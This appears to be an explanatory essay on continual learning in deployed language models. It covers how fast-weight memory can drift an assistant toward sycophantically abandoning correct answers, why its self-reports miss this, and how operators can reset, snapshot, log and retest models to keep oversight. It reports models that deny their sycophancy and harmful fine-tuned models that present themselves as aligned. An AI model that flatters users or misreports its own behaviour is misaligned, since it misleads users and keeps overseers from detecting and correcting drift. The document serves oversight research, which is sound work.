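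In a hypothetical case, an operator lets a personal assistant keep its fast weights for a month while its slow weights stay fixed. At release, the assistant gave up a correct answer 10 percent of the time when its user objected. After the month, it does so 40 percent of the time. This could happen if conversations tended to continue pleasantly when the assistant gave in, and the memory therefore stored values that favor agreement under keys for objections. "Are you sure?" would then produce a query that retrieves those values and raises the odds of giving in sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9. The user now asks the assistant whether it has become more agreeable.

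The assistant could answer from its stored self-description, but that comes from the slow weights, so at best it gives the rate at release. It probably gets even that rate wrong. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of how often models abandon correct answers, the models nearly always denied doing so, and the correlation between their self-reports and their behavior was only 0.03.

The assistant could instead reread its transcripts to check whether it has become too agreeable. If it had given in to 5 of the first 50 objections to a correct answer and 20 of the last 50, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. But the assistant has to judge which of its original answers were correct, and if it has become too agreeable, it may decide that the user was right. It also has no advantage over anyone else who reads the transcripts. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured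 rates for some exam subjects, the models' predictions for other subjects correlated with their actual behavior at 0.38. A different model given the same record scored 0.37. Across all the kinds of behavior tested this way, the different model did better, at 0.28 compared with 0.19.

The transcripts also don't show what caused the change. The user may have learned to argue more persuasively. To find out, the operator could send the same objections to two copies of the assistant, one with the month's fast weights and one with an empty memory. If the first copy gives in more often, the stored state is responsible.

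Direct access to the memory would give the assistant a different kind of information, about how it would act now in a particular case. If asked how it would respond to a user's objection to a particular answer, it might simulate the exchange, retrieve the values that favor agreement and correctly predict that it would give in. It would not learn that it used to hold firm, because the matrix contains no copy of its earlier values. Even with perfect access to the present state, the assistant couldn't detect a change without something to compare that state with, such as a transcript, a saved state or the empty memory it began with.

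### Twenty facts, one after another

A developer might try to keep a model's account of itself current by writing a new sentence about its behavior into the weights after every update. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, show how difficult this could be. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained an adapter and merged it into the model before training the next. They then tested whether the model could state or apply the earlier facts.

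After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 when each fact had been presented as the same statement in two fixed formats. With 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. For a second set of facts, the corresponding figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

What mattered most was how the model learned the later facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote one fact and then ten others:

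| How the model learned the first fact | Correct if later facts came as repeated statements | Correct if later facts came as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Writing the first fact carefully did nothing to protect it. If the same is true of self-descriptions, a developer can't make one last by training the model on it thoroughly once, because whether it survives will depend on every later update. O'Neill and colleagues did not test self-descriptions, and their facts deliberately contradicted what the model already knew, which may have made them easier to lose. Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, so the size of the updates may explain part of the difference.

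A stored fact can still affect a model's probabilities after the model stops giving it as an answer. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, yet the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later. However, these measurements cover only one sentence per fact and do not show that the answers were recoverable.

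Updates from real news involve a similar trade-off. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested updates to Qwen3-8B from four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, using 500 facts that had changed. For every method that updated the weights except GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, knowledge of new facts and of stable facts moved in opposite directions.

### The file that was tested and the model that runs

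An update can also make other people's accounts of a model outdated. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification". Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact file of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning produces a different file.

This method lets the operator recover the released weights after training. To save space, developers often round each weight to one of 16 levels and store the level's number. Suppose three neighboring levels are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, so the operator can train a weight from 0.20 to 0.24, run the model with that value, and round it to get the released value back. The update is also kept in a separate file, which the operator can subtract at any time. In tests on released Qwen3 and Gemma models,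 updates within these narrow ranges stored 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts.

The model that answers users still has 0.24 in that position. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one, because updates can lower performance. In their measurements, scores on three general benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points over a cycle of six updates, and the score on a fourth fell by 13.7. The rounding intervals also have limited room. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they estimate the total capacity at about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first update stores. Once that capacity is used up, the operator has to round the weights to new levels and issue a new file.

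An inspector who checked the agreeable assistant's slow weights would find exactly the file that the developer had tested, even if the assistant's behavior had been changing for a month. The fast-weight state is also part of the running model, so a test result is complete only if it specifies that state.

### Resetting, copying, logging and retesting

The simplest remedy is to reset the memory, which Antonelli and colleagues describe as standard practice in test-time training. If the slow weights haven't changed, clearing the fast weights restores the model that the developer tested, and the old self-description is again as accurate as it was at release. But the user loses the useful facts and preferences the assistant had learned. A reset also destroys the evidence of what changed unless the operator saves the fast weights first.

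Dated copies preserve that evidence. An operator can load the states from day 1 and day 30 into identical models and ask both the same questions, or return to day 20 if something went wrong on day 21. The storage needed depends on the size of the memory. A model with 48 fast-weight layers, each with 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, has about 25 million fast weights. At two bytes per number, each copy takes 50 megabytes, and a month of daily copies takes 1.5 gigabytes per user, or 1.5 petabytes for a million users. Old copies may also retain information that a user has since asked the company to delete. Going back to day 20 discards the useful learning since then as well as the harmful, because one passage's effect on a fast-weight state generally can't be subtracted from a later state.

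A readable log beside the weights would let the assistant and its user look up what the assistant has read and when, and could include the source. Models can use written facts far better than facts stored by successive updates. O'Neill and colleagues' original model stated a fact correctly in 91 percent of its answers when the fact was in its prompt. But repeated updates can damage this ability. Accuracy on harder questions about facts that were in the prompt but never trained on fell from 83.3 to 73.9 percent after 20 updates with varied examples.

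A log takes up storage and context, and it creates a private record that the operator has to protect. It also records the causes of a change but not its effect. The agreeable assistant's log might contain hundreds of friendly conversations but no statement that the assistant now gives in too easily. Someone would have to analyze the log or test the assistant to discover that.

Repeating behavioral tests after a model updates shows directly how its behavior has changed, whatever the model says about itself. Yoshida and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as costly, incomplete and burdensome to repeat for many versions of a model, and personal fast weights give every user a different version. Rare failures are especially hard to find: if a harmful answer occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Testers should use a copy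 of the user's fast weights, because the test questions would otherwise change the user's memory.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes tracking how far a model's safety drifts with each update. Measuring this requires testing the model with its weights shifted in several directions, which takes a lot of computation during training, so the paper tries to identify the training examples that speed up the drift. Repairing any problem a test finds may also take a lot of work. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that conventional alignment training is designed as a single pass, so a developer has to rerun the whole process to account for later changes.

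An operator could reduce this burden by testing only when there is a sign of change, such as a large difference between two dated copies, an unusual log or a report from a trained reader. The assistant's own account could be another sign. In the studies of repeated fine-tuning, a model that began to call itself harmful usually was harmful. Reassuring answers were much less informative, since three of Weckauff and colleagues' harmful models identified with the aligned system every time.
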